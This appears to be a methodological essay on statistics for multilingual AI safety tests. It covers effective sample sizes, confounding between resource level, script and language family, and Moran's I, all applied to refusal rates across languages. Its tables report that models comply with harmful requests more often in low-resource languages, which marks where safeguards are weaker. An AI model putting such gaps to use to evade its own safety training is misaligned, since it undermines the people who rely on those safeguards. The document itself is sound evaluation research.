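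The link between linguistic diversity and road deaths is a different kind of mistake. It remained after controlling for the distances between countries, and Roberts and Winters suspect that a third variable, such as political stability, affects both. Correcting for relatedness would not reliably fix this, because the analysis is missing a predictor.

Roberts and Winters chose their examples for effect, so the examples don't show how common spurious correlations are. But the problem also affects hypotheses that researchers seriously propose. Bromham and colleagues used data on 50 countries to reexamine the theory that infectious disease made some societies more authoritarian and less democratic. They found that the associations with disease were weak or absent once they accounted for the countries' relatedness and proximity.

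### What has to be correlated

It is easy to conclude from all this that related languages must never appear in the same regression. That's too strong. Suppose an analyst predicts refusal rates from resource level:

refusal rate = a + b × resource level + error

A language's error is the difference between its actual rate and the rate the formula predicts. Ordinary regression assumes that these errors are uncorrelated across languages, but it allows the languages and their scores to be similar. If a model refuses 86% of harmful requests in both Danish and Norwegian, and the formula predicts 86% for both because both have plenty of text, then resource level accounts for the similarity and the assumption still holds. Errors are non-independent if, for example, Danish coming out five points above its prediction makes it more likely that Norwegian is above its prediction too. The two languages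 then provide partly redundant evidence.

Whether languages are independent depends on which score the analyst is predicting and which predictors the model already includes. The same 23 languages could be strongly dependent for one score and independent for another. Adding a predictor can remove the dependence if that predictor is what the related languages had in common.

Some researchers prefer to leave relatedness out rather than commit to a particular family tree. Bromham and colleagues reply that this isn't the cautious choice it seems to be. An analysis of countries that ignores relatedness assumes that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe.

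### The effective number of languages

The cost of relatedness is easiest to see for an average. Assume that the errors of any two languages in the same family have a correlation of ρ, that languages in different families are uncorrelated, and that all languages vary equally. The average of m related languages then has a variance of

(variance of one language ÷ m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The second factor is Kish's design effect again, with languages in a family taking the place of answers in a language. Dividing m by it gives the equivalent number of independent languages. With a correlation of 0.5, the 12 Indo-European languages are equivalent to 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8, independent languages. Adding more Indo-European languages hardly helps, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

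The 23 languages fall into families of 12, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. For a plain average over n languages, the effective number of languages is

n² ÷ Σ m(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where the sum runs over families. With ρ = 0.5 the sum is 78 + 6 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 94, so the effective number is 529 / 94, or about 5.6. The standard error of the average is therefore twice what it would be for 23 unrelated languages.

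That is a poor return on 23 languages, and the reason is that a plain average gives more than half of its weight to a family worth less than two languages. The most precise average gives each language a weight proportional to 1 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), so that Japanese counts 6.5 times as much as German. Its effective number of languages is

Σ [m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)]

which comes to about 10. Both figures depend heavily on the assumed correlation:

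| Correlation within families | Plain average | Best-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 8.6 |

The weights also change the average. Qwen's unweighted average refusal rate over the 23 languages is 67.4%, and its weighted average is 61.2%, because most of the languages in which Qwen does well are Indo-European. Neither figure is right for every purpose. A company whose users mostly write in Spanish and German, for example, would do better to weight languages by number of users.

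### Why relatedness can also help

Most people care more about whether refusal rises with resource level than about an average over 23 languages. That question concerns a slope or a difference, for which the effective number of languages can be badly misleading.

A study might compare four languages, two with a lot of text and two with little, and estimate the gap by subtracting the average refusal rate of the second two from that of the first two. Each language's error has a standard deviation of 10 points. If all four languages were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would also be 10 points, which we call the naive standard error. The languages might instead form two related pairs, with an error correlation of 0.8 within each pair.

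The effect of relatedness depends on which languages are high-resource. Suppose German and Dutch are the high-resource pair, and Zulu and Xhosa the low-resource pair. Any peculiarity that German and Dutch share, such as a word that tends to trigger refusals, affects the gap between the pairs and looks like an effect of resource level. With a variance of 100 per language and a correlation of 0.8 within each pair, each pair's average has a variance of 100 × 1.8 / 2 = 90. The gap therefore has a variance of 180 and a standard error of 13.4 points, 1.34 times the naive standard error of 10.

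If the languages are instead German and Luxembourgish, and Indonesian and Malay, each pair has one language with a lot of text and one with much less. Subtracting within a pair cancels out whatever the two languages share. The difference within a pair has a variance of 2 × 100 × 0.2 = 40, and the average of two such differences has a variance of 20. The standard error is therefore 4.5 points, or 0.45 times the naive one. An analyst who ignored relatedness would be too cautious and might dismiss a real effect as noise.

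| Resource level differs | True standard error | Compared with the naive one |
|---|---|---|
| Only between pairs | 13.4 points | 1.34 times |
| Within each pair | 4.5 points | 0.45 times |

In general, the naive standard error is off by a factor of √(1 + ρ) when resource level differs only between pairs and √(1 − ρ) when it differs within each pair. The first case is worse in practice, because the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation of 10 points from the data. German and Dutch have the same resource level, and so do Zulu and Xhosa, so the residuals reflect only the small differences within each pair. Regression software would typically estimate the standard deviation at about 4.5 points and report a standard error about a third of the true one.

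In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) found the same kind of error in a much larger sample. They simulated data for 236 countries in which the predictor had no effect on the outcome, and varied how strongly each variable clustered among related or neighboring countries. Ordinary regression gave too many false positives when both variables clustered at least moderately. When shared ancestry accounted for 80% of the variation in both, the false-positive rate was 36% instead of the expected 5%. When proximity accounted for 80%, the rate was 77%.

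A multilingual safety test therefore needs a check on whether resource level follows language family. In the 23-language study it does so only partly. Indo-European has languages in all three tiers, and Sino-Tibetan has Chinese in the high tier and Burmese in the low one. Assuming a within-family correlation of 0.5 raises the standard error of Qwen's 57-point gap between the high and low tiers only from 5.9 to 6.0 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the low tier, where refusal rates vary most, and its six languages belong to five families. Relatedness therefore adds very little uncertainty to this comparison, although it adds a lot to the average over the study's languages.

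### Whether models treat related languages alike

A correlation of 0.5 within language families is only an assumption, and there is less reason to expect a correlation in language models' behavior than in human customs. Tonga inherited its customs from an older Polynesian society, but a model's refusals in Dutch don't descend from anything that existed when the Germanic languages split up.

Related languages could end up with similar refusal rates in two ways. The first is shared vocabulary. *From Text to Thought* puts the overlap between the vocabularies of Italian and Spanish at 80%, and "bomba" means "bomb" in both. A model that has learned to refuse requests containing the Spanish word is therefore more likely to refuse them in Italian. The second is transfer, in which training in one language changes a model's behavior in another. If transfer is stronger between related languages, safety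 training in Spanish should improve safety in Catalan more than in Tamil.

*Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) provides the broadest recent evidence on transfer. It covers 266 languages from 33 families and three tasks: labeling parts of speech, analyzing the grammar of sentences, and sorting sentences by topic. In each experiment, Blaschke et al. trained a model on a task in one language and tested it in another without further training. For each test language, they correlated the scores with several measures of its similarity to the training languages.

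Relatedness mattered a good deal in some of these experiments. One set of topic classifiers used short strings of characters, with all text converted to the Latin alphabet. Their transfer performance had an average correlation of 0.55 with relatedness and 0.61 with vocabulary similarity. These two measures are hard to separate because they correlate with each other at 0.87. For grammatical analysis, the best predictor of transfer was similarity of sentence structure, with a correlation of 0.57.

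But when the topic classifiers used representations from multilingual BERT, a language model that Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, no measure of similarity had an average correlation above 0.27. Accuracy depended more on whether multilingual BERT's own training data included the languages. It averaged 68% when the data included both languages, 47% when it included only the test language and 33% when it included neither. Relatedness was still somewhat useful in this experiment. Training on the test language's closest relative gave an accuracy 8 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 12 points below for the language with the most similar sound patterns.

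The topic classifiers built on multilingual BERT are the most like a modern chatbot, because both learn from many languages at once. Their results give the least support to the idea that relatedness matters much, and suggest that exposure to a language in training matters more. But Blaschke and colleagues didn't test refusals or any task in which the model writes an answer.

In *Probing Multilingual BERT for Genetic and Typological Signals*, Rama, Beinborn and Eger (2020) gave multilingual BERT single words for up to 207 concepts in 99 languages and recorded its numerical representation of each word. They averaged the distances between words with the same meaning to get a distance between each pair of languages, then built a tree of the languages by repeatedly joining the closest groups.

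The tree was close to the one linguists have drawn. To compare the two, Rama and colleagues took sets of four languages that linguists divide into two related pairs, such as Spanish with Italian and Russian with Ukrainian. The tree from the model's best layer differed from the linguists' tree on 17% of these sets. In a regression on several kinds of distance, ancestry was the strongest predictor and similarity of grammatical structure the weakest. Together, the predictors explained 23% to 55% of the variance, depending on the layer and the word list.

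The distances also showed patterns other than ancestry. In a plot of them, Rama and colleagues found the Indo-European languages Hindi and Bengali next to Tamil, Malayalam and Telugu, which are Dravidian languages of southern India. Russian and Ukrainian appeared with Kazakh and Azeri, two Turkic languages whose word lists were also in the Cyrillic alphabet.

These distances are only weak evidence about refusals. Multilingual BERT is a 2018 model that doesn't answer requests, and it was given only isolated words. The results of Aziz and colleagues also suggest that a model's internal representations don't by themselves determine whether it refuses, so two languages could have very similar representations and still have very different refusal rates.

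### Estimating the correlation for refusal rates

Since the general evidence is mixed, researchers have to estimate the correlation from the safety scores themselves, not from results for other outcomes. When Claessens and colleagues reanalyzed 12 published correlations between countries, they estimated that 7% of the variation in confidence in institutions followed shared ancestry, compared with 89% for women's participation in the workforce. After they corrected for ancestry or proximity, six of the 12 correlations were compatible with no association, and the other six remained.

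The published refusal rates for Qwen give a rough estimate of the correlation between two languages of the same family. An analysis of variance, which compares the spread between families with the spread within them, gives a correlation of about 0.3, with a 95% interval from 0 to about 0.8. If the correlation were 0.3, a plain average over the 23 languages would be about as precise as an average over eight independent languages.

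But this is the correlation of the raw rates, and judging a claim about resource level requires the correlation of the errors that remain once resource level is in the model. Subtracting each tier's average from the rates of its languages and repeating the calculation gives an estimate slightly below zero, with an upper limit of about 0.4. So there is no sign that related languages deviate from their tier averages in the same direction. In three related pairs, one language is above its tier's average and the other is below: Arabic is 8 points above and Amharic 24 below, Sinhala is 13 above and Hindi 8 below, and Yoruba is 15 above and Swahili 6 below.

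This is weak evidence of independence. It covers only one model, only four of the eight families have more than one language, and an upper limit of 0.4 allows for a correlation large enough to matter. The calculation also treats English and Hindi as equally close relatives of German, although English is closer, so it could miss a correlation among close relatives. And because refusal rates vary much more in the low tier than in the others, the six languages there largely determine the result.

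In the high tier, all eight Indo-European languages score above Chinese and Japanese, by 5.7 points on average. The gap could be a family effect, but it could just as well be due to something about Chinese and Japanese, whose refusal rates are only half a point apart. Linguists have not shown those two languages to be related, but Japanese took much of its writing system and vocabulary from Chinese.

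## Shared scripts and language contact

An analysis that allows for correlation only within language families treats Japanese and Chinese as unrelated, but a model could mishandle both because they share characters. Family labels don't capture similarities that come from a common script or from contact between speakers.

### From characters to tokens

Computers store each character as one or more bytes. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* that an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, what readers see as one character can combine a consonant with several vowel signs, each taking three bytes.

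Most tokenizers get their vocabulary through byte-pair encoding. Training starts with the 256 possible bytes as the only tokens. A program finds the two tokens that most often appear side by side in a sample of text, merges them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. In a mostly English sample, "t" and "h" merge early, and common words eventually become single tokens.

Tokenizers seldom merge the bytes of a rare script into longer tokens. Amharic borrowed the word "bomb" but writes it with three Ethiopic characters, which take nine bytes. In the worst case, the model receives nine tokens, each only part of a character. *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tokenizer tests, describes this fallback to byte-level fragments in languages missing from the tokenizer's training data.

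Tokenizer fertility measures how finely a tokenizer splits a language:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

*Tokka-Bench* (2026) reports a fertility (average tokens per word) of 1.3 for English and 1.7 for German with the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss, and 7.5 for Hindi with the much older GPT-2 tokenizer. Czech and Polish range from 2.2 to 3.7 depending on the tokenizer, although both use the Latin alphabet. Fertility therefore depends on more than the script, and it can differ between models for the same language.

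The formula also requires a word count, but Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese don't put spaces between words. *Tokka-Bench* counts tokens per character for such languages and gets 0.37 for Thai with Gemma 3, which isn't comparable to 1.3 tokens per word for English. Shah and colleagues defined fertility as tokens per space-separated word and correlated it with sycophancy. Taken literally, that definition counts a whole Khmer phrase as one word, so Khmer would have a high fertility under any tokenizer. Three of their five zero-shot languages have this problem, and the correlation doesn't control for language family or resource tier.

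### How a shared script produces shared errors

Languages that use the same script can share tokens. The Swahili word for bomb is "bomu", so a tokenizer may use the token "bom" in both Swahili and English. A model learns one set of numbers for each token, so safety training in English can also change how it handles the Swahili word. This doesn't always help, because the same spelling can have different meanings in different languages, as with "Gift", which means "poison" in German.

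Hindi and Urdu, by contrast, are closely related but use different scripts. Their speakers can hold an everyday conversation with each other, and the word for a bomb is "bam" in both languages. But the word is written in Devanagari in Hindi and in Arabic script in Urdu, so the written forms share no characters. Grouping by family puts Urdu with Hindi and separates Swahili from English, while grouping by script does the opposite.

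Languages that share a script can also have correlated errors. If a model misunderstands requests in Amharic because its tokenizer breaks the Ethiopic script into small fragments, it will probably also misunderstand Tigrinya, which uses the same script, and both languages will score below what their resource level predicts.

### Studies of script and safety

Few safety studies have measured the effect of script or fertility, and those that have use weak controls. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful prompts in seven African languages. It separated refusals and harmful answers from deflections, in which the model neither refuses nor helps, usually because it seems not to have understood the prompt. Models deflected more often in Amharic, the only one of the seven written in a non-Latin script, than in Hausa, which has a comparable resource level. Akinode and colleagues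 suggest that script is the main reason. The comparison roughly controls for language family and resource level, since both languages are Afro-Asiatic, but it covers only one pair of languages.

The benchmark has three sets of prompts in each language alone, and the gap differs between them. These are the average deflection rates over the nine models with full published results:

| Prompts | Amharic | Hausa |
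|---|---|---|
| Translated from an existing English list | 7% | 9% |
| The same list adapted to African settings, then translated | 22% | 18% |
| New prompts by writers in Nigeria, then localized | 37% | 17% |

The script is the same in all three rows, so it can't explain the pattern by itself. The third set began in Nigeria, where many people speak Hausa and few speak Amharic, so the prompts may have suited Hausa better. Local names may also be especially hard for a model to process in Ethiopic script.

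Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured how often ten models agreed to fetch a web page for a harmful request. Across seven languages, this rate had a correlation of −0.16 with bytes per character. With so few languages, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, and the test doesn't control for language family or resource level. Bytes per character also doesn't measure fertility (tokens per word), which depends on the tokenizer.

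A large safety gap can occur even in a language written in a familiar script. The models fetched the page for 47% of harmful requests in English, 54% in Chinese and 58% in Hindi, but 74% in Igbo and 77% in Haitian Creole. Igbo and Haitian Creole both use the Latin alphabet, and Haitian Creole takes most of its vocabulary from French.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) examines guard models, which screen the actions of AI agents. One small guard's verdicts flipped in 11.1% of cases in Amharic and 10.8% in Swahili. Amharic was the only language in a non-Latin script, and according to the study, separating the effects of script and resource level would require more languages.

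One study, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), puts fertility and resource level in the same regression. Its outcomes are two measures of how Qwen3-32B internally represents its assistant character. Common Crawl share, the measure of resource level, predicted both, while fertility predicted only similarity to English. The result also held among the 26 languages that put spaces between words. But the regression did not control for language family and did not test refusal.

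*IndicSafe* (2026) goes too far in ruling out script coverage as a cause of safety differences among 12 South Asian languages. Its evidence is that two tokenizers produced no unknown tokens, but a tokenizer can avoid these by splitting words into tiny pieces, so their absence is weak evidence that a model reads the words well. The two tokenizers also come from IndicBERT and XLM-R, not from the chat models whose refusals the benchmark reports.

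A clear effect of fertility in one model might not carry over to another. *The Token Tax* (2025) regressed accuracy, not safety, on fertility across 16 languages. On elementary mathematics, fertility accounted for 52% of the variance in accuracy for Aya 23 35B and 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fertility was the only predictor in these regressions, so even the 52% could partly reflect resource level.

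Rewriting a language in Latin letters doesn't reliably help language models recognize unsafe prompts. In *BanglaShield* (2026), models labeled 47% of unsafe Bangla prompts as safe when they were written in Bangla script and 63% when they were written in Latin letters.

### Borrowing and convergence

Languages also become more alike through contact between their speakers, most simply by borrowing words. The Japanese and Korean words for bomb, "bakudan" and "poktan", are the same compound of Chinese roots. Japanese uses Chinese characters for the word and Korean uses its own alphabet, Hangul, so the two written forms have no characters in common for a tokenizer to match.

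Contact can also change grammar over centuries. Linguists call a region where this has happened to several languages a linguistic area. Thai, Khmer and Burmese come from three different families, but their speakers have long been neighbors in mainland Southeast Asia. All three have few word endings and use special counting words with numbers. A regression that controls for language family would still treat them as unrelated.

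*Controlling for Descent and Area in linguistic typology* (2026) compares controls for language family and area when testing a claimed link between word-order patterns in 1,786 languages. The coefficient was −0.158 without controls, −0.063 with a control for area and −0.026 with one for family. The link lost statistical significance only with the family control, so descent mattered more than area in this case. But the area control used just six areas and put Korean and Portuguese together in Eurasia, so it could have missed much of the effect of contact.

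Text that mixes languages is a language model's equivalent of language contact. A Hausa news site may carry English headlines, and a Tagalog forum post may be full of English terms. A model trained on such pages can learn connections between languages that neither language family nor geography would predict. English has this kind of contact with nearly every language on the web.

A comparison by Akinode and colleagues suggests that mixing English into prompts can affect safety test results. GPT-5.2 deflected 31% of the localized Amharic prompts but 15% of the versions that mixed in English. In Swahili, the rate was about 5% whether or not English was mixed in. If prompts in one language contain more English terms than those in another, their scores may differ for that reason alone. However, the Amharic result doesn't separate the effect of language contact from that of script, because mixing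 in English also replaced Ethiopic characters with Latin ones.

### Japanese and Korean

Japanese and Korean are the hardest case in the 23-language study by Aziz and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B refuses 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese and 50.5% in Korean, compared with tier averages of 83.5% and 69.8%. The table shows how many percentage points each language is above or below its tier average, with three other Asian languages for comparison.

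| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −26.5 | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| Korean | −19.3 | −4.2 | +2.9 |
| Chinese | −1.5 | −2.4 | −4.3 |
| Hindi | −2.8 | +0.2 | −8.1 |
| Thai | +1.5 | +0.3 | +7.1 |

Among the 17 high- and medium-resource languages, Japanese and Korean fall furthest below their tier averages in both Llama and Gemma. In Llama, no other language in those tiers is more than 3 points below its tier average. If chance alone decided the order, a particular pair would take the bottom two places one time in 136. But a linguist could name perhaps ten pairs of similar languages, such as Spanish and Italian, and the chance that one of those pairs would take the bottom two places is about 7%. This suggests a common cause but is far from proof. Gemma's result is weaker additional evidence than it seems, because all the models got the same prompts.

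The low scores also appear with a different grader. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the study that introduced PolyRefuse, translated the answers into English and graded them with another classifier, WildGuard. Llama complied with 25.0% of harmful requests in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean, but at most 11.9% in every other language except Yoruba. Qwen also complied slightly more in Japanese and Korean than in any other language except Yoruba, but its rate in Thai was almost as high.

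The published rates can rule out the simplest versions of several explanations:

- **Structure.** Hindi shares the verb-final order of Japanese and Korean, yet Llama's refusal rate in Hindi is close to its tier average. Structure is also the same whichever model you test, so it can't by itself explain why Korean does well in Qwen.
- **Script and contact.** Japanese shares its characters with Chinese, not Korean, and both languages borrowed heavily from Chinese. If either connection were the cause, Llama should also do badly in Chinese, but it is only 1.5 points below average there. Contact between Japanese and Korean themselves remains possible.
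- **Translation.** Aziz and colleagues translated the prompts back into English and scored their similarity to the originals from 0 to 100. Japanese scored 93.2, Korean 92.7 and Thai 90.3, yet Llama does better in Thai. The check would miss unnatural phrasing, and Llama could be more sensitive to that than Qwen.
- **Training data.** This fits best, because it can differ between models. Meta may have given Llama few safety examples in either language. But the refusal rates contain no direct evidence of this.

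Combinations of these explanations also survive. For example, Llama might have had too little training to cope with a structure that Qwen handles well.

Llama's low scores in Japanese and Korean are close to one observation if Meta neglected both in a single decision about which languages to cover, and two observations if the scores have separate causes. With an error correlation of 0.8, for example, the two would count as about 1.1 independent languages in an average, but a single pair is not enough to estimate the correlation.

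Whether Japanese and Korean count as independent evidence matters little for Llama's gap between the high and medium tiers, which is 13.7 points with the two languages and 13.4 without them. It matters much more for the claim that verb-final languages are less safe, because citing both as confirmation might treat one coincidence as two pieces of evidence.

### Checking for leftover likeness

Instead of arguing about each pair, an analyst can check whether similar languages have similar residuals. The first step is to fit the model, for example with resource tier as the predictor, and calculate each language's residual. The next is to compare residuals within and between scripts, or between near and distant languages. Moran's I puts the result in one number:

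I = (n ÷ W) × (Σ wᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ ÷ Σ eᵢ²)

Here n is the number of languages, eᵢ is the residual of language i, and the residuals average zero. The weight wᵢⱼ measures how closely languages i and j are linked, and W is the sum of all the weights. If the weight is 1 for languages that share a script and 0 otherwise, I is the average product of the residuals of linked languages, divided by the average squared residual. I is positive when the residuals of linked languages tend to have the same sign. With no pattern, its expected value is about −1 / (n − 1), or −0.05 for 23 languages.

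The result can depend on a single label. Shah and colleagues classify Chinese, Japanese and Korean as having one script, "CJK", although Hangul looks nothing like Chinese characters. Applying both groupings to the residuals of the 23-language study gives these values:

| Grouping of scripts | Linked pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Japanese together, Korean separate | 38 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
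| Chinese, Japanese and Korean together | 40 | 0.13 | −0.02 |

Llama's value rises almost entirely because the second grouping links Japanese and Korean. Even then, it is only about 1.5 standard errors above the value expected by chance. A more careful test would shuffle the residuals among the languages within each tier thousands of times and count how often I is at least as high.

For geography, the weight can be 1 for languages within a cutoff distance, or can shrink as distance grows. The cutoff matters here too. Seoul is about 1,150 km from Tokyo and 950 km from Beijing, but Tokyo and Beijing are about 2,100 km apart, so a cutoff of 1,500 km links Korean to Japanese and Chinese but not Japanese to Chinese. English and Spanish have no sensible single location. An analyst should report results under several choices of weights, and if likeness remains under most of them, a spatial model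 can account for it.

A value near zero is weak reassurance in a study this small. Of the 38 linked pairs in the first grouping, 36 join two Latin-script languages, so the check could hardly detect an effect of any other script. The low-resource languages also dominate Qwen's value, as they dominated its correlation within families. Dividing each residual by the standard deviation of its tier would reduce that problem.

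## Resource level mixed up with family, script and grammar

Languages with little text often also have an unusual script or grammar, so a comparison of high- and low-resource languages is partly a comparison of scripts, grammars and families.

### Why some languages have so much text

*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) identified the language of 100,000 longer documents from Common Crawl. Ten languages accounted for about 85% of the documents. Eight of the ten are Indo-European, and seven use the Latin alphabet.

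The number of speakers explains only part of this. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. On logarithmic scales, speaker numbers accounted for about 30% of the variation in model counts. Breton, with around 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Occhini and colleagues point to the role of institutions. Nearly all of the best-supported languages are official languages of a state or an international body, and the European Union also supports minority languages.

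Wealth probably matters as well. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) found that the GDP of a language's users predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of users did. The two predictors are strongly correlated, so the data can't fully separate them. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) traces the gaps between languages to colonial rule, though it argues this more from theory than from measurement.

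Resource level may overlap with language family and script because a few rich states, many of them European, built the schools, publishers and networks that produce text, and most of their people spoke Indo-European languages and wrote in Latin letters. The alphabet itself didn't produce the text, since missionaries and colonial governments also spread it to many African languages, including Yoruba and Swahili, which still have little text online.

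### Confounders and mediators

A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. Even if script had no effect on refusal, Latin-script languages would still have higher refusal rates on average, because the same historical events that spread the Latin alphabet also led to plenty of text in many of those languages. Comparing languages with the same resource level removes this source of confounding.

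A mediator is a step between a cause and its effect. Controlling for a mediator removes the part of the effect that runs through it.

Tokenizer fertility, the number of tokens per word, is a good test case because both script and training data affect it. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared how many tokens the same texts needed in 45 scripts. The median script needed 8.6 times as many as Latin, and Limbu, a script from the eastern Himalayas, needed 31.7 times as many. The scripts that needed the most tokens were also the least represented in web text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of script. Training data matters a lot. The same Chinese text takes 3.8 tokens per word with the tokenizer of LLaMA-2, which Meta trained mostly on English, and 1.6 with that of Baichuan2, a model trained largely on Chinese.

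Shah and colleagues hypothesize that a shortage of text weakens safety behavior through its effect on tokenizer fertility (the average number of tokens per word). If they are right, a study should control for fertility only if it aims to estimate the effect of the shortage that doesn't pass through fertility, and not if it aims to estimate the total effect.

| Question | Resource level | Fertility |
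|---|---|---|
| Does more text raise refusal, by any route? | The cause | Leave out |
| Would more text help if the tokenizer stayed the same? | The cause | Hold constant |
| Does script affect refusal, by any route? | Hold constant | Leave out |
| Does finer splitting lower refusal? | Hold constant, along with script | The cause |

For example, more text might raise a language's refusal rate by 30 points, 10 of them through better tokenization. A regression that controls for fertility would then estimate the effect of text at 20 points. That estimate is right for a developer who plans to add text to an existing model and keep its tokenizer, but too low for one who is building a model from scratch.

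Controlling for a mediator such as fertility can also create a false pattern. Among languages with the same fertility, those in an unusual script generally needed more training text to reach it. A comparison of scripts at equal fertility would therefore compare unusual-script languages that have a lot of text with Latin-script languages that have little, and the unusual scripts could look harmless or even helpful. Also controlling for resource level would fix this, unless something unmeasured affects both fertility and refusal. For example, a developer who cares about Korean may give it both more of the tokenizer's vocabulary and more safety training.

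### Script, grammar and tier in the 23-language study

In the study by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B refuses 12.3 points more often in Latin-script languages than in the others. But seven of the nine Latin-script languages are high-resource, compared with three of the other 14. These are the average refusal rates, with the number of languages in parentheses:

| Script | All tiers | High | Medium | Low |
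|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 74.9% (9) | 86.8% (7) | none | 33.2% (2) |
| Other | 62.6% (14) | 82.8% (3) | 74.4% (7) | 26.6% (4) |
| Gap (points) | 12.3 | 4.0 | – | 6.6 |

Most of the original gap disappears within tiers. A regression on tier and script combines the two within-tier gaps into an estimate of 5.0 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 14, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

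The remaining gaps may not be caused by script either. In the high tier, Russian is the only Indo-European language that doesn't use Latin letters, and its rate of 86.4% is almost the same as the Latin-script average. The 4-point gap comes from Chinese and Japanese, which differ from the rest in family as well as script. In the low tier, Yoruba and Swahili are the only Latin-script languages and also the only Niger-Congo languages. Subtracting harmless refusal, which is very high in Yoruba, reverses the gap, leaving these two with an average of 8.8 points and the other four languages with 18.5.

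The other two models don't give a consistent answer. The table shows how many points higher the refusal rate is in Latin-script languages.

| Model | All tiers | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.1 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 11.7 | −4.2 |

Llama's 11.7 points are mostly due to Japanese, and without it the gap would be 2.5.

The gap between tiers holds up far better. Qwen's refusal rate falls by 53.6 points from the high to the low tier among Latin-script languages, and by 56.2 points among the others. It also falls within each of the three families that have languages in more than one tier. The Indo-European average falls from 86.8% in the high tier to 70.0% in the medium tier and 41.4% in the low tier, where Sinhala is the only Indo-European language. In the Sino-Tibetan family, the rate is 81.3% for Chinese and 29.5% for Burmese.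 In the Afro-Asiatic family, Arabic and Hebrew average about 76%, compared with 4.4% for Amharic. Neither script nor family can therefore explain most of the difference between tiers, but something else associated with scarce text, such as poor translations, still could.

Grammar is harder to rule out. Seven of the languages normally put the verb at the end of the sentence: Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Persian, Burmese, Sinhala and Amharic. Qwen's refusal rate is 21.6 points lower in these than in the other languages overall, and 5 to 7 points lower within each tier. Combining the tiers gives a gap of 6.9 points, with an interval from about −1 to 15. This evidence is slightly stronger than the evidence for script, but all seven languages also use a non-Latin script. The study includes no verb-final language written in Latin letters, such as Turkish or Basque, so it can't separate the effect of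 grammar from that of script.

### Empty cells and extrapolation

An empty cell is a combination of traits that no tested language has. Regression software doesn't usually warn you about empty cells. A regression of Qwen's rates on tier and script predicts 79.4% for a medium-resource language in Latin script, although the study has none. It adds the 5 points for Latin script, estimated from the other two tiers, to the medium-tier average of 74.4%.

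This is extrapolation because it assumes that the script gap is about the same in every tier, which only a test in languages like Danish or Finnish could check. You could let the gap differ by tier (an interaction), but then you couldn't estimate the gap in the medium tier from the data.

As you add traits, many combinations soon have no languages in them. Eight families, three resource tiers and two groups of scripts make 48 combinations, and the 23 languages fill 13 of them. A better choice of languages would fill some of the rest, but not all, since there is no high-resource Niger-Congo language to test.

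A narrow sample of languages can make the estimate meaningless. One of the three groups of tasks in *DEPART* covered only 12 languages, all from South Asia. The paper considers this too few to identify the effects of script and family, and doesn't report how much of the variation language traits explained in that group.

### Collinearity

Even when no cell is empty, very few languages may break the pattern. Two predictors that rise and fall together are collinear, and a regression has trouble telling their effects apart. The variance inflation factor measures the cost:

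variance inflation factor = 1 ÷ (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the two predictors. Compared with uncorrelated predictors, the variance of each estimated effect is multiplied by this factor, and the standard error by its square root. With a correlation of 0.5, standard errors grow by only 15%. At 0.7 they grow by 40%, and at 0.95 they more than triple. If there are several other predictors, r² becomes the share of variance in one predictor that all the others together account for.

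In the 23-language study, tier accounts for 37% of the variance in whether a language uses Latin script. The variance inflation factor is therefore 1.6, so the standard error of the script gap is only 26% larger than it would be if tier and script were uncorrelated. The interval is so wide mainly because the study includes few languages, especially in the low tier, and less because of collinearity with tier.

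Collinearity makes estimates imprecise but doesn't bias them. Leaving out one of the predictors is usually a bad remedy because the estimate for the other then includes both effects. *DEPART* is a typical case. Its language traits together explained 79% of the differences between languages on understanding tasks and 92% on reasoning tasks, yet the separate intervals for fertility and for three kinds of distance from English all included zero. The study attributes this to their overlap with script and family, which were in the same model. "Not significant" here means that the analysis couldn't separate their effects.

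For the same reason, a ranking of predictors by importance is easy to misread. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) trained a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, to predict which languages models do well in. Measures of resource level came first, distance from English third and language family last. The study concludes that relatedness contributes little once resource level is accounted for. But distance from English contains much of the information in family, so family could rank low because the random forest got that information from distance instead.

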